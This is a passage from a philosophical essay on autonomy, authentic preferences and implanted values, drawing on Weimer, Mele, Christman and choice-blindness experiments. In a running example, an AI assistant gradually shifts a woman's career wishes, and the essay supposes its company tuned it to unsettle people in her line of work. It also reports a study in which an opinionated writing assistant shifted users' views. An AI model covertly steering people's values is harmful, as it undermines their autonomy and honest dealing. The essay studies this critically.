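2. She can shed it if that review leads her to judge, rationally, that shedding it would be best.

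Beth fails at the first step and Alice at the second. Between reviews, a person can spend long stretches on what Weimer calls "auto pilot", noticing relevant evidence if it turns up but not looking for it.

Which evidence is relevant depends on the preference and the person. An unfamiliar flavour of ice cream may give someone a reason to reconsider her favourite flavour, but hardly her moral values. Someone who already knew that flavour when she chose her favourite has no reason to reconsider her choice. Similarly, a scholar who long ago examined and rejected an argument can dismiss it at once when he hears it again, but a less well-read colleague with the same opinions may need to think about it.

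This gives history a role even in the part of the view that concerns the present. If Ruth studied the pay in other careers before deciding that she wanted to leave, she can ignore one more article about it, but if she never looked, she may need to review her desire. Weimer is undecided about people who should have considered the evidence at the start, as perhaps Alice should have, since she is an expert on addiction. One option is that evidence she should have considered earlier cannot now create a need for review. The other, which seems better, is that neglecting this evidence made her desire less autonomous from the beginning. The danger is just as serious whether or not she should have foreseen it, and she is just as badly off if she cannot respond to it.

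Weimer also considers a weaker first step, which requires only that a person has never neglected evidence that called for a review. This would be easier to check, since it concerns what she has done rather than what she would do. But someone who had never met any such evidence would pass even if she had become incapable of responding to it. Ruth may have gone seven months without hearing a serious argument for staying, so her record is a poor guide to how she would respond to one.

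The combined condition is meant to be necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. Weimer notes that a victim of brainwashing might satisfy it despite having played no part in acquiring the preference. Weimer assumes, without defending the claim, that she would still lack autonomy with respect to that preference, and expects a complete theory to add a requirement about how preferences develop. A supporter of a purely forward-looking test could accept both steps, reject the assumption, and say that the victim's preference has become her own.

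### Luther and the devoted father

A simpler test might require only that a person be able to drop the preference, but the men in two of Weimer's examples would fail it. The first, taken from Frankfurt, is Martin Luther. According to a famous story, he told the Diet of Worms, the assembly before which he had to answer for his attacks on the Church, "Here I stand; I can do no other." The second, taken from Mele, is a father so devoted to his children that he cannot even weaken his devotion. Both men are practically unable to shed their values in Mele's sense, which means that their psychology prevents them from bringing about the conditions under which they could shed the values, and those conditions will not arise by themselves.

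Few people would conclude that Luther's convictions or the father's love lacked autonomy. A man who could drop his faith whenever he liked would not seem to hold it very seriously. In a passage that Weimer quotes, Christman similarly observes that people are often in states they cannot revise without "tremendous pain, effort, or even outside assistance". A test of autonomy that requires people to be able to drop their values is therefore too strict.

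Weimer's solution is to change the evidence and see how the person responds. Suppose that on the evening before his appearance, Luther sees reliable proof that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages behind Luther's reforms only a generation earlier. If he is too committed to take this in, or takes it in but cannot adjust his views, his inflexibility begins to look less like integrity. The historical Luther seems to have been more open than the slogan suggests. He reportedly said in the same speech that he would not retract unless Scripture or clear reason convinced him, and historians dispute whether he spoke the slogan at all.

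This shows why Luther differs from Alice, although neither can drop the attitude they have. Luther cannot give up his views because he sees no good reason to, and he might be able to if he found one, whereas Alice has found a reason to stop and still cannot. A person's inability to change her mind does not threaten her autonomy when that inability depends on her continuing to see things as she does.

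The father's new evidence is a threat. In Mele's version, CIA agents convince him that they will make sure his children flourish if he rids himself of his parental values, and will destroy their lives if he does not. Because he loves his children, he has a decisive reason to stop loving them. Weimer holds that if he cannot see this reason, his values control him. If he sees it but cannot change, he is, like Alice, stuck with values he rationally prefers to lose.

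### Attachments that make people who they are

Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about whole ways of life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* recounts, John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people have a supreme interest in shaping, pursuing and revising their own life plans. Communitarian critics replied that people's identities come largely from families, religions and other communities. People do not choose many of these attachments, and they can give up some of them only with great personal loss, if at all.

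Michael Sandel put this objection to Rawls in a 1984 essay, reprinted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). Sandel thinks Rawls's theory relies on an "unencumbered self", a person who always stands at some distance from her values. No project could be so essential to her that turning away from it would call into question who she is. Sandel argues that some loyalties are that essential, and that people who live by them understand themselves through them, for instance as members of a particular family or citizens of a particular republic. He says someone incapable of such attachments would be "wholly without character, without moral depth".

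Sandel thinks people can reflect on what has shaped them and so gain some distance from their history, though this distance is "always precarious and provisional". Luther could fit this description and also meet Weimer's condition. He might have had no idea who he would be without his faith, and still have been able to recognise a forged passage when he saw the proof.

Communitarians also argue that people mostly follow habits they never chose, and stop to think mainly when those habits fail. They add that too much questioning can do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a marriage, which would not last long if the couple constantly reopened basic questions of love and trust. Weimer can agree with both points, since a person on auto pilot also follows habits until something gives her reason to stop.

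Will Kymlicka, one of Rawls's liberal defenders, also gives up the idea that people should always be choosing. He insists only that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination" (1989, quoted in the encyclopedia). This matters most when an attachment is harmful. The encyclopedia gives the example of an oppressed woman, who has a fundamental interest in being able to question traditional ideas about what makes a good wife and mother.

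Kymlicka (1988), in *Liberalism and Communitarianism*, explains why the ability to choose could matter even when a person seldom uses it. He writes because he thinks some things are worth saying, and he values freedom because it allows him to say them. He argues that the view that choosing is valuable for its own sake misdescribes why people do things. It also implies that it is a good idea to decide afresh each morning what sort of person to be, and that someone who had made twenty choices about whom to marry would, other things being equal, have a better life than someone who never had reason to question the first. Kymlicka finds this perverse, because commitments give a life much of its value and people do not question a real commitment every day.

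This reply addresses the complaint that liberals want people to treat their deepest ties as options, but it does not show that every tie can be revised. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that, to make their case, the critics need only one attachment so fundamental that a person cannot set it aside, at least not without serious psychological damage. A psychoanalyst might say this about some people's attachment to their mothers, and a gay activist might say it about sexual identity. The encyclopedia responds that liberal rights would still have practical benefits, such as security and political stability, even if liberals were wrong about the self. That may be enough to defend liberal politics, but it does not support using revisability to judge particular preferences.

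### How much revisability to require

A gay man living under a government that executes gay men might rationally judge that it would be best to be rid of his desires, yet be unable to change them. Mele's condition and Weimer's both imply that he does not possess those desires autonomously. They imply the same about the love of the father whom the CIA has threatened. Yet it would be very odd to tell either man that his desires or his love were not really his own. Each would gladly keep them if other people stopped threatening him.

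The best response is to separate autonomy from authenticity. Neither person governs the attitude in question, because neither can keep or drop it as they judge best. But an attitude can belong to someone without being under their control. If this is right, a person's inability to revise a preference is good evidence that she is not self-governing with respect to it, but much weaker evidence that the preference is not hers. Alice's craving seems alien to her partly because she objects to the craving itself and the danger it puts her in. The father doesn't object to loving his children, only to what the CIA will do about it.

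The requirement is most convincing for preferences that depend on beliefs about the world, because new evidence can undermine them. Luther's reforms depended on what the Bible said. Ruth's wish to leave depends on her beliefs about her partner, her prospects elsewhere and how she would feel in five years, any of which could turn out to be false. Her love of animals depends much less on such beliefs, and it would not count against that love if no argument could change it.

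Even for preferences of this kind, it is unclear how quickly a person must be able to change. Mele's condition applies to a period of time, and whether it is met can depend on the period chosen. Alice may be unable to shed her craving this month but able to do so over three years. That ability would help her little, since the drug may harm her in the meantime. A year of gradual change could be fast enough for a preference that is doing no urgent harm, such as Ruth's wish to leave while she is only thinking about it.

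Needing help to revise a preference should not count against a person's autonomy. Weimer says Beth is able to quit partly because she has access to rehabilitation. If the clinics closed, she might be unable to act on a decision to quit, even though nothing in her mind had changed. So whether someone can revise a preference depends partly on her surroundings, including whether other people will help.

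A person may also be unable to drop a preference but able to avoid acting on it. After successful treatment, Alice might still crave heroin every day but never take it. Weimer treats control over one's desires and control over one's actions as separate parts of autonomy, and thinks a fully self-governing person has both. Control over actions can be missing while control over desires is intact, as in Mele's example of a wounded soldier who thinks clearly about how to live but cannot move or communicate. Weimer says the soldier has lost much of his autonomy, whereas Christman would say that such circumstances make people less free but not less autonomous. On either view, Ruth could be fully able to reconsider her wish to leave but unable to act on it because she has no savings.

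The hardest thing to specify is how much evidence should prompt a review. Weimer holds that there is a fact of the matter but does not say what determines it. An outsider who applied a low standard could accuse almost any committed person of failing to think again, yet religious believers do not lose their autonomy each time they decline to argue with a stranger at the door. The combined condition is less intrusive than it may appear, since it requires the person to consider the evidence but not to reach the conclusion the outsider favours. But someone still has to judge whether the evidence was serious and whether the review was rational, and people who disagree about the preference are likely to disagree about that too.

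Setting the level very low would not make people more autonomous. Someone who reconsiders her career whenever she hears a persuasive case against it is easy to push around. Ruth's love of veterinary work was open to revision, which is how seven months of conversation could change it. If she had held it a little more firmly, she might have noticed sooner what was happening and asked whether the conversations had given her any new reason to leave.

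## Reflection over time and the problem of implanted values

In 1991, Christman judged a desire by whether the person had resisted it as it developed, or would have. He later gave up that test, and in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* he judges a desire by how the person would respond to it now if she thought about it for long enough and knew where it came from. Ruth may have drifted into wanting to leave veterinary work without objecting, and still reject the desire once she sees how she came by it. Or she may look back over the seven months, dislike some of what happened, and still want to leave.

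### Christman's five conditions

The theory covers what Christman calls basic organizing values and commitments, so it applies to Ruth's career but not to how she takes her coffee. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its conditions in full. In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to such a trait if:

1. She can form effective intentions to act on it, which takes social, bodily, emotional and cognitive skills.
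2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. We can suppose that she reflects on it critically and at length, in a variety of conditions, and in light of an adequate description of how it arose.
4. After reflecting in this way, she would not be alienated from it. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, given the values and sense of herself that organise her life over time.
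5. No distorting factor would constrain this reflection.

The first two conditions concern competence, and the other three concern authenticity. Christman calls his account of competence incomplete, but he generally intends the five conditions together to be enough for autonomy.

In an earlier essay, Christman describes a person alienated from a trait as feeling bad about it and finding it constricting, as though it were an outside force. The trait moves her less than her other motives do, and she wants to reject it, change it and resist its effects. A person can lack enthusiasm for a trait without being alienated from it. Everyone has some inner conflict, and Christman thinks it may be healthy to accept this with a little irony. Ruth could have mixed feelings about leaving and still pass the test.

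The essay also shows how history enters the test. Christman imagines a revolutionary who recovers a suppressed memory of being kidnapped and tortured, and discovers that this is the only reason she is so devoted to the cause. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. The test depends on her attitude to the devotion in light of its history, which can differ from her attitude to the history itself. For example, someone may think that his parents were too strict and still accept the way he turned out.

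This version handles several cases better than the 1991 test. Alice, the addiction specialist who deliberately made herself a heroin addict, never resisted her craving as it developed, but she fails this version because she is alienated from the craving now. The gay man whose government executes gay men passes if he wants to be rid of his desires only because of the danger, which seems right. And because the imagined reflection extends over time and across different circumstances, it matters less that Ruth would have objected on a bad Monday but not on the Thursday.

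Christman does not require people to be able to revise their commitments. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks some commitments define people so completely that requiring this would be "an unrealistic demand". Luther therefore passes Christman's test if he would stand by his faith on reflection, whether or not he could give it up. The ability to change matters only once a person has rejected one of her own traits. Christman says that if she is alienated from a trait and cannot get rid of it, she is not autonomous with respect to it.

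### Why the reflection is hypothetical

Christman thinks the simpler requirement for autonomy, that a person be able to reflect, is too weak, because she might never use that ability and carry on with traits she would find unacceptable if she looked at them. Actually reflecting is not enough either, since an unwilling addict may see exactly what is wrong with his life and be unable to change it.

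This separates Christman from anyone who relies on revisability alone. Suppose Ruth would drop her wish to leave if she reconsidered it, but has not yet done so. The wish fails Christman's test even though she could revise it, because by her own lights it needs correcting.

Requiring everyone to carry out the reflection would do some harm. Christman imagines a woman who tells her long-time partner at breakfast that she has been reflecting on the value of their relationship. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. Examining a commitment privately can also weaken it. A hypothetical test avoids this problem because nobody has to actually reflect.

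Reflection over time helps less with Christman's other example, the hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to his estranged wife. When he reflects, he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern for a relative, although he breaks into cold sweats at the thought of Sue leaving. His feelings are a better guide to him than his reflections. If he thought about Sue for another year in the same frame of mind, he might only become more convinced that he feels nothing more than friendship.

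The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries instead that merely hypothetical reflection is too weak a requirement. A person could spend her life in "the deepest dogmatic slumber", never wondering how she ought to live, and still count as fully autonomous if she would have been content with her commitments had she examined them. The reviewer also thinks this conflicts with the book's politics. Christman wants people to speak for themselves in public life, but a hypothetical test lets others conclude on a person's behalf that she would have accepted her values. If she need not do any reflecting herself, it is unclear why her word should carry special authority.

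The complaint about slumber has more force against Christman's account of self-government than against his account of authenticity. A farmer who has never questioned his love of his land has done little to govern that part of his life, but it would be strange to say the love is not really his. The complaint about authority applies to both accounts. The company behind Ruth's assistant could claim that she would have been happy with her wish to leave if she had thought it over, and nobody could check. Her actual reflection would be better evidence, but not conclusive, because people in choice blindness experiments have given reasons for choices they never made.

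Quante questions what Christman means by "alienation". In some passages Christman seems to mean any failure to embrace a trait fully, but in others he means deep alienation, which leaves a person so divided that she cannot present "a minimally settled sense of herself" to others. If every degree of alienation counts, the test requires nearly as much as the wholehearted endorsement Christman set out to avoid, but if only deep alienation counts, it rules out very little. Ruth could dislike her wish to leave, think it unworthy of her, and still pass the test because she still functions.

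Quante denies that a person becomes less autonomous by examining one of her traits and condemning it, because doing so uses her capacity for critical self-evaluation, which Quante considers crucial to autonomy. If her autonomy is impaired, the cause is something else, such as being too torn to act. Quante's view is plausible for autonomy but not for authenticity. A settled wish to disown a trait, held after long and clear thought, is about the strongest possible sign that the trait is not one's own.

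Quante's most damaging question is whose standards govern the imagined reflection. If they are the person's own, any flaws in those standards will carry over into the result. If they are general assumptions about what is rational and what people need, the test applies an outsider's standards to her life instead of her own. Christman's emphasis on the person's own life story suggests that he must choose her own standards, so his test depends a good deal on how she acquired them.

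### Deciding that a desire is worth keeping

The philosopher Mikhail Valdman requires that the reflection actually take place. He holds that a person's autonomy doesn't depend on how her desires arose. In his view, a desire becomes autonomous when she has engaged with it in the right way, which Weimer summarizes as having deliberated and decided that it is worth keeping and acting on.

Valdman's view depends on the past, but only on what the person has done with a desire since she acquired it. Meyers also considers this, but she counts tacit acceptance, whereas Valdman requires a decision. Ruth's wish to leave is not her own just because she could reconsider it. Suppose she takes a week off, thinks through her finances, her quarrel with her partner and the animals she has had to put down, and decides that leaving is worth it. On his view, the wish is then hers, whatever the assistant contributed,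 though it was not hers in the months she had it before that week.

Weimer replies that Valdman's view and the usual origin tests are both too demanding. Many desires seem autonomous even though they had poor origins, were never deliberated about, or both. Ruth's love of animals might be an example, since it began when she was four and she has never deliberated about whether to keep it. Weimer prefers a more flexible theory, built on Mele's, in which a desire can become a person's own in several ways.

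Valdman could loosen the requirement and count thirty years of choosing to work with animals as a decision. But that would make it harder to exclude Martin, the surgeon who spent decades acting on his parents' ambitions without ever asking whether he shared them. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* treats this as a general problem with theories based on reflection, because modest accounts of rational self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples and more robust ones exclude people who seem autonomous. It proposes asking instead whether a person's actions flow from her substantive commitments. That test suits Ruth's love of animals, but it leaves open whether a commitment that someone else put into her would count.

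Andrea Westlund offers another variant, which requires people to be ready to answer for their commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one is prepared to consider and answer other people's criticisms, and Westlund counts her as autonomous even if the critics never convince her. Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, explains that this takes more than skill in argument. A deeply deferential wife may argue well but hear every challenge as meant for her husband, whereas an answerable person feels that she herself owes a reply. Someone whom nobody has ever challenged can have this attitude too. Westlund thinks it "domesticates" the obscure processes that shaped a person's values, because the person can now review both the values and the processes. But Westlund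 has come to agree with her critics that answerability is better not described as a test of authenticity. Even if Ruth could answer every objection to leaving, and so governed herself in that respect, it would not follow that her wish to leave is part of who she is.

### When the implanted value does the judging

All these tests rely on a person's own judgement, which someone could tamper with. Mele's brainwashed philosopher is called Professor Beth here because Weimer's heroin addict is also named Beth. Professor Beth's brainwashers did not need to make her any worse at thinking to give her Ann's devotion to philosophy.

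Weimer reports that David Shoemaker tried to distinguish victims of mind control from other people by suggesting that implanted attitudes are not the victim's own because she cannot critically reflect on them and change them. Weimer answers that a manipulator does not have to shield the new values from criticism. The manipulator can make them so central to the victim's identity that she usually relies on them to evaluate everything else and seldom evaluates them. According to Weimer, this happens in Mele's story.

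Suppose Professor Beth spends a month reviewing her life. She drops her choir because rehearsals take time from her book, and decides to limit contact with her sister to a short call once a month. Finally she asks whether philosophy deserves all this, and concludes that it does, since nothing else she can think of matters half as much. She is sincere and makes no mistake in reasoning. But she has judged her devotion to philosophy by that same devotion, and the brainwashers had already removed the values that might have counted against it.

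She has now decided that her devotion is worth keeping, as Valdman requires, and she can defend it to anyone who asks. She could cut back her hours if she judged that best, but she has no standard that would lead her to that judgment. Adding another level of reflection would not help. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) describes the corresponding problem for Frankfurt. If a desire is a person's own because she endorses it from a higher level, one can ask what gives that endorsement the authority to represent her, and then ask the same about the level above it.

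Christman's test seems better placed, because Professor Beth has to reflect in light of an adequate description of her past. That description includes the brainwashers, and Ann's does not. Weimer nonetheless expects the test to have trouble with psychological twins, because a person's present psychology dictates how she would respond. The point is easier to see with some notation. Let *M* be a person's present psychology, let *h* be the history of her devotion to philosophy, and let *R*(*M*, *h*) be her reaction on learning that history, which is either acceptance or alienation. The twins' results are then:

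- Ann: *R*(*M*, ordinary life)
- Professor Beth: *R*(*M*, brainwashing)

Because *M* is the same in both, the results can differ only if a person with *M* would recoil from having been brainwashed. Whether Professor Beth's devotion is authentic therefore depends on how Ann would react if she came to believe falsely that someone had brainwashed her into loving philosophy.

Ann might be horrified, or she might equally say that it was the best thing that ever happened to her, since otherwise she would have wasted her life on choirs and short working days. If Ann would say that, Professor Beth will say it too and pass the test. A manipulator who can choose *M* can also choose one that accepts every possible *h*. An origin test avoids this result because it depends directly on *h*, whatever the victim thinks of it.

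Christman might reply that the two women are not quite alike, because Professor Beth can remember caring about other things. His fourth condition concerns whether she can fit her devotion into an acceptable story of her life, and her story has a sudden break. But many people's life stories have breaks. Religious converts say they were lost and then found, and Professor Beth can say she frittered away her talent and then grew up. She now judges whether such a story is acceptable by the values the brainwashers gave her.

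The objection is most serious when someone replaces a person's values wholesale. Ruth's case is less extreme, since seven months of conversation changed what she wants to do but probably didn't change most of her values. But if the assistant also persuaded her that a good life consists in protecting one's own peace of mind, she will approve of leaving partly because of a standard that came from the assistant, as the wish to leave did.

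### Excluding reflection that the same influence shaped

Christman's fifth condition offers an obvious reply: reflection does not count if distorting factors guarantee its result. His examples are drugs that prevent settled concentration, torture or intimidation that stops a person from considering other ideas, and schooling that gives her little chance to ask questions and reach her own conclusions. He includes the condition to prevent a regress in which manipulated reflection certifies manipulated choices.

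Professor Beth's devotion to philosophy seems to be such a factor, since the result of her reflection was never in doubt. But Ann's devotion guarantees the same result, and Luther's faith may have settled his reflection too. If every value strong enough to settle the outcome distorts reflection, then people's deepest commitments are the least likely to be their own, which is the result Christman wanted to avoid. If a value distorts reflection only when a brainwasher put it there, Ann passes and Professor Beth fails, but only because their values have different origins.

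Defining distortion without mentioning origins, for instance as anything that makes a person insensitive to good reasons, covers drugs and intimidation but not the case of Professor Beth, who responds to reasons exactly as Ann does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes the general point that it is very hard to distinguish reasoning that confers autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without relying on the idea of autonomy that the distinction is meant to explain.

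Mele openly accepts the appeal to history. His bypassing condition exempts a preference if the person's other attitudes, present or past, would support her identifying with it. Weimer notes that Mele limits this exception by excluding support from any attitude that was itself produced by bypassing she did not ask for and that she is practically unable to shed. Suppose the brainwashers also gave Professor Beth an unshakable admiration for people who sacrifice everything to their work. Under Mele's condition, that admiration could not support her identifying with her devotion to philosophy. Her earlier values could count as support, but under them many things mattered more than philosophy.

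This reply does bring origins back, though it can give them a smaller role than an origin test does. Where a preference came from need not settle whether it is the person's own, but where her other attitudes came from affects whether their support for it counts. This is reasonable, since agreement between two witnesses also means less if one of them told the other what to say.

The exclusion has to stop somewhere, because if Ruth also had to set aside everything she absorbed as a child, she would have nothing left to judge with. The reply works best against an influence that is recent and limited. Ruth had views about cruelty, debt and letting people down long before she had an assistant, and she can use them to judge whether leaving makes sense. She should not rule out leaving just because it conflicts with her older views, since she may have learned something in seven months, perhaps that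 exhaustion is not a virtue. But if leaving looks foolish by every standard she held a year ago, and sensible only by ones she picked up in the conversations, she has reason to be suspicious of it.

Professor Beth cannot easily make this comparison. She remembers that she once cared about her choir, but she no longer feels drawn to it, so she may see her old interest as bad taste.

### More skills and more points of view

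Another reply is that reflection should involve more than comparing one thing with another. Meyers's seven groups of skills draw on feelings, memories, imagination and conversation, and a manipulator would have to control all of these to be sure of the result. Jude's reasoning missed the evidence of his cold sweats. Christman's test allows for such evidence, because alienation is partly a feeling and the imagined reflection takes place under varied conditions. Professor Beth might be content in her office, but then hear her old choir through a church door and find that she does not want to walk past.

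Real influence is rarely thorough, so this reply is stronger in practice than it looks in Mele's story. The assistant may persuade Ruth that she wants to leave without changing how she feels when a sick calf gets to its feet. If she notices that feeling and takes it seriously, she has a check on her reasoning that the assistant probably did not supply. A person who relied on reasoning alone would lack this check.

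Other people can also prompt someone to rethink implanted values. A friend who knew Professor Beth before the brainwashing still has the values she lost, and can tell her what she used to love and why. Westlund thinks that cultures and traditions are usually complex enough to give critics some basis for challenging even deeply rooted values. She accepts that there may be exceptions, but insists that an answerable person whom nobody has challenged is still open to rethinking in a way that an unanswerable person is not.

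Listening to critics is no guarantee, because a person also uses her values to decide which critics are worth hearing. Professor Beth may listen politely to her friend and conclude that he never understood philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to Westlund's view, using Benson's student, who spends so much on her appearance. Someone who has fully embraced an oppressive norm often explains confidently why she follows it. The student could answer every challenge, perhaps more fluently than a student who had begun to have doubts.

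The outside viewpoints also have to be independent. Ruth gains little from asking five friends if all five have discussed their own jobs with the same assistant and come away with the same view of work. One old colleague who has never used the assistant may be more useful, even if he is less perceptive.

This reply makes a person more likely to discover an implanted value, but it does not distinguish between the twins, Ann and Professor Beth. They have the same skills and would weigh the same objections from the same friend in the same way. If Professor Beth used all her skills, consulted everyone she knew and still found nothing wrong, someone who thinks her devotion is not her own must be relying on how she got it.

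### Accepting the value as her own

The twins are a problem only for someone who wants to distinguish between them, and Frankfurt doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wider family of "coherentist" theories, on which autonomy depends on whether a person's motives fit her own point of view, regardless of that point of view's origin or content. Valdman's view also allows Professor Beth's devotion to become autonomous, but only after she has decided that it is worth keeping.

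There is a good case that implanted values can become a person's own after some time has passed. Suppose that ten years later, Professor Beth has written two books, trained students she is fond of, and turned down an offer to run a music school after seriously considering it. Telling her that her love of philosophy still belongs to the dean would be insulting and probably false. Trying to restore her old values by the same methods would be a second assault on her.

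The same answer is much harder to believe about the morning after the brainwashing. Professor Beth has had no chance to test her new values, and they replaced others that she had refined over many years. Coherentist theories treat the two dates alike if her attitudes fit together equally well on both.

Coherentist accounts also imply that erasing more of a person's old values can make her new ones more authentic. If the brainwashers had been careless and left some of Professor Beth's old values in place, she would feel torn, might come to see her devotion as an intrusion, and would then have good grounds for disowning it. Because they were thorough, she feels no conflict, and the devotion counts as her own. A coherentist can reply that calling the devotion authentic gives the dean no credit, and that erasing more of her makes the dean's wrong worse. That is fair, but it still seems wrong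 that a manipulator can make a preference someone's own by destroying the values that would have led her to object.

Over the ten years, she gains friendships, disappointments, knowledge of other kinds of work and some experience of getting old, none of which the brainwashers gave her. These could have turned her against philosophy. If she has taken them seriously and is still devoted to it, her devotion has support beyond the implanted value. Repeated approval would add no support if it rested only on that value.

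### Combining origin with revisability

Mele and Weimer both consider how a preference arose and whether the person can give it up. Roughly, Mele's bypassing condition rules out a preference only if it does badly on both counts, whereas Weimer requires it to do well on both. In the table, "passes" means only that the condition does not rule the preference out.

| Preference | Did it bypass her capacities? | Can she shed it if she judges that best? | Mele's bypassing condition | Weimer's combined view |
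|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon's choice of physiotherapy | No | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Alice's craving, once she wants to stop | No | No | Passes | Fails |
| An implanted wish that its owner can examine and drop | Yes | Yes | Passes | Fails |
| An implanted wish that its owner cannot drop | Yes | No | Fails | Fails |

Professor Beth's place in the table depends on what "can" means. She may be practically unable to shed her devotion in Mele's sense, like the father who cannot weaken his love for his children. But she might well cut back if she came to judge that best, as Weimer's second step requires. She seems able to revise her devotion only in Weimer's sense, because the brainwashers changed what she would judge best but not her willpower. A combined test that used only this more generous sense would have to rely on its historical half to rule out her devotion.

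The third row matters most for a forward-looking view. Suppose a woman wakes up with an implanted wish to move to the coast that she can examine and drop. Mele's condition does not rule the wish out even on the first morning, before she has thought about it. That is too quick, although Mele could add other requirements. Weimer's 2009 view rules the wish out because of how it began, which becomes too strict if she looks into the move carefully, lives by the sea for twenty years and would hate to leave. Weimer's later idea that a desire can become a person's own in several ways fits her case better.

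A better combination would let the answer change over time. An implanted preference is not the person's own at first, but it can become hers if she can give it up, examines it by standards that did not come from the same source, and keeps it. This uses Valdman's point that engaging with a desire can make up for a bad beginning, and adds a restriction on which standards count. The restriction is partly an origin test, and the argument about twins suggests that some such test is unavoidable. A purely forward-looking test gives the same result for Professor Beth and Ann on the morning after the brainwashing, so its supporters must accept that they are equally authentic.

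The combination would demand too much if everyone had to trace the source of every standard before trusting anything they wanted. Quante, writing about autonomy in general, makes a helpful proposal: treat people as autonomous by default and look more closely only when there is a specific and well-founded challenge. Applied to authenticity, this means that Ann's love of philosophy counts as hers unless someone has a reason to think otherwise. Proof of what the dean did is such a reason in Professor Beth's case. Her own approval is then no longer enough to settle whether her devotion is hers, though the proof does not show that it can never be.

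The challenge to Ruth's wish is weaker, because she knows only that it grew during months of conversation with a system whose effects on her she cannot trace. The challenge would be stronger if she learned that the company had tuned the assistant to unsettle people in her line of work. She could then start by writing down her reasons for leaving and marking those she would have recognised as reasons a year ago. If the dead animals and the unpaid bills are among the reasons she marks, she has a case for leaving that does not depend on anything the assistant taught her to care about.

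## Whether people notice and undo changes that AI makes to their views

Ruth's list of reasons can only be as accurate as her memory of what she thought a year ago. Psychologists have tested how well people keep track of their own preferences by secretly replacing the option a person chose with one they rejected. These tests usually cover minutes rather than a year. Even so, many people do not notice the swap, a failure called choice blindness.

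### Defending a choice one did not make

In the original experiment, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People immediately noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps. Even when they had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, the figure was no higher than 27%.

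Most people who missed a swap explained their supposed choice, and their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. In some explanations, they mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been their reasons for choosing. In others, they described the face they had actually picked, which suggests that some trace of the original preference survived.

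People may not care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tried the method on political views in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They ran one experiment with 140 participants and a second with 232. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with twelve policy statements on a 100-point scale. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, but the software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read their answers aloud, and the other half also explained them. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button. All participants rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

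Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they accepted an alteration, their next rating was on the altered side 73% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. A week later, their rating was still on that side 41% and 47% of the time, whereas only 11% to 17% of ratings crossed the midpoint when the software had not altered the answer. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since people were more likely to accept an alteration if they held the original view weakly. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, because the software chose at random which to alter. By that measure, the false feedback moved ratings by 12 or 13 points within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

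Explaining an altered answer may have had two opposite effects. Among people who accepted the alteration, those who explained the altered answer moved about 10 points further than those who only read it out. But people who had to explain their answers corrected more of the alterations, roughly 55% compared with 45%, though this difference could be due to chance. Across all altered answers, explaining made no reliable difference.

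People also missed many swaps in other studies, but findings on whether their preferences changed were mixed. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) found that people detected no more than 22% of altered political answers during a Swedish general election. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident about altered answers than about their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. An earlier experiment with faces, which Strandberg and colleagues cite, found a change in preference that had disappeared a week later. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, as paid raters do to help train AI models, and detected only 9% of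 200 swaps.

These results make the reasons a person gives weaker evidence that she has examined a preference. Ruth can tell her friends why she wants to leave, but some of these participants could also explain why they supported a policy they had opposed a few minutes earlier. Meyers can still say that sensible answers are enough reason not to interfere with someone's decision. Valdman, who requires actual deliberation, needs a way to distinguish it from a defence invented on the spot.

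The results count less against the tests themselves. Participants in the second political experiment spent about a minute and a half explaining their answers, whereas Christman has in mind long reflection in a variety of conditions. His test also requires an adequate description of how the attitude arose, and these people had a false one. Participants who accepted an alteration were still able to revise their views, since they could all have pressed the button, but nothing had prompted them to do so. The researchers revealed the alterations only after the final ratings, so the experiments do not show how many people would have gone back to their old view if they had known.

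People corrected more alterations when their original view was strong and they were confident about it. People who scored higher on a short test of analytical thinking also corrected more, but interest in politics made no clear difference. Ruth would surely notice if someone told her she had always hated animals. She might not notice if she began to misremember how often she used to enjoy Mondays, and an old email to her sister would be a better guide than her memory.

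### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Choice blindness experiments rely on a trick that AI systems do not normally play on people. A writing assistant that completes sentences can do something related, because people may treat the words it suggests as their own.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and the attitudes the writers reported in a survey afterwards. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people who used the assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and were also more likely to say they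 held that opinion.

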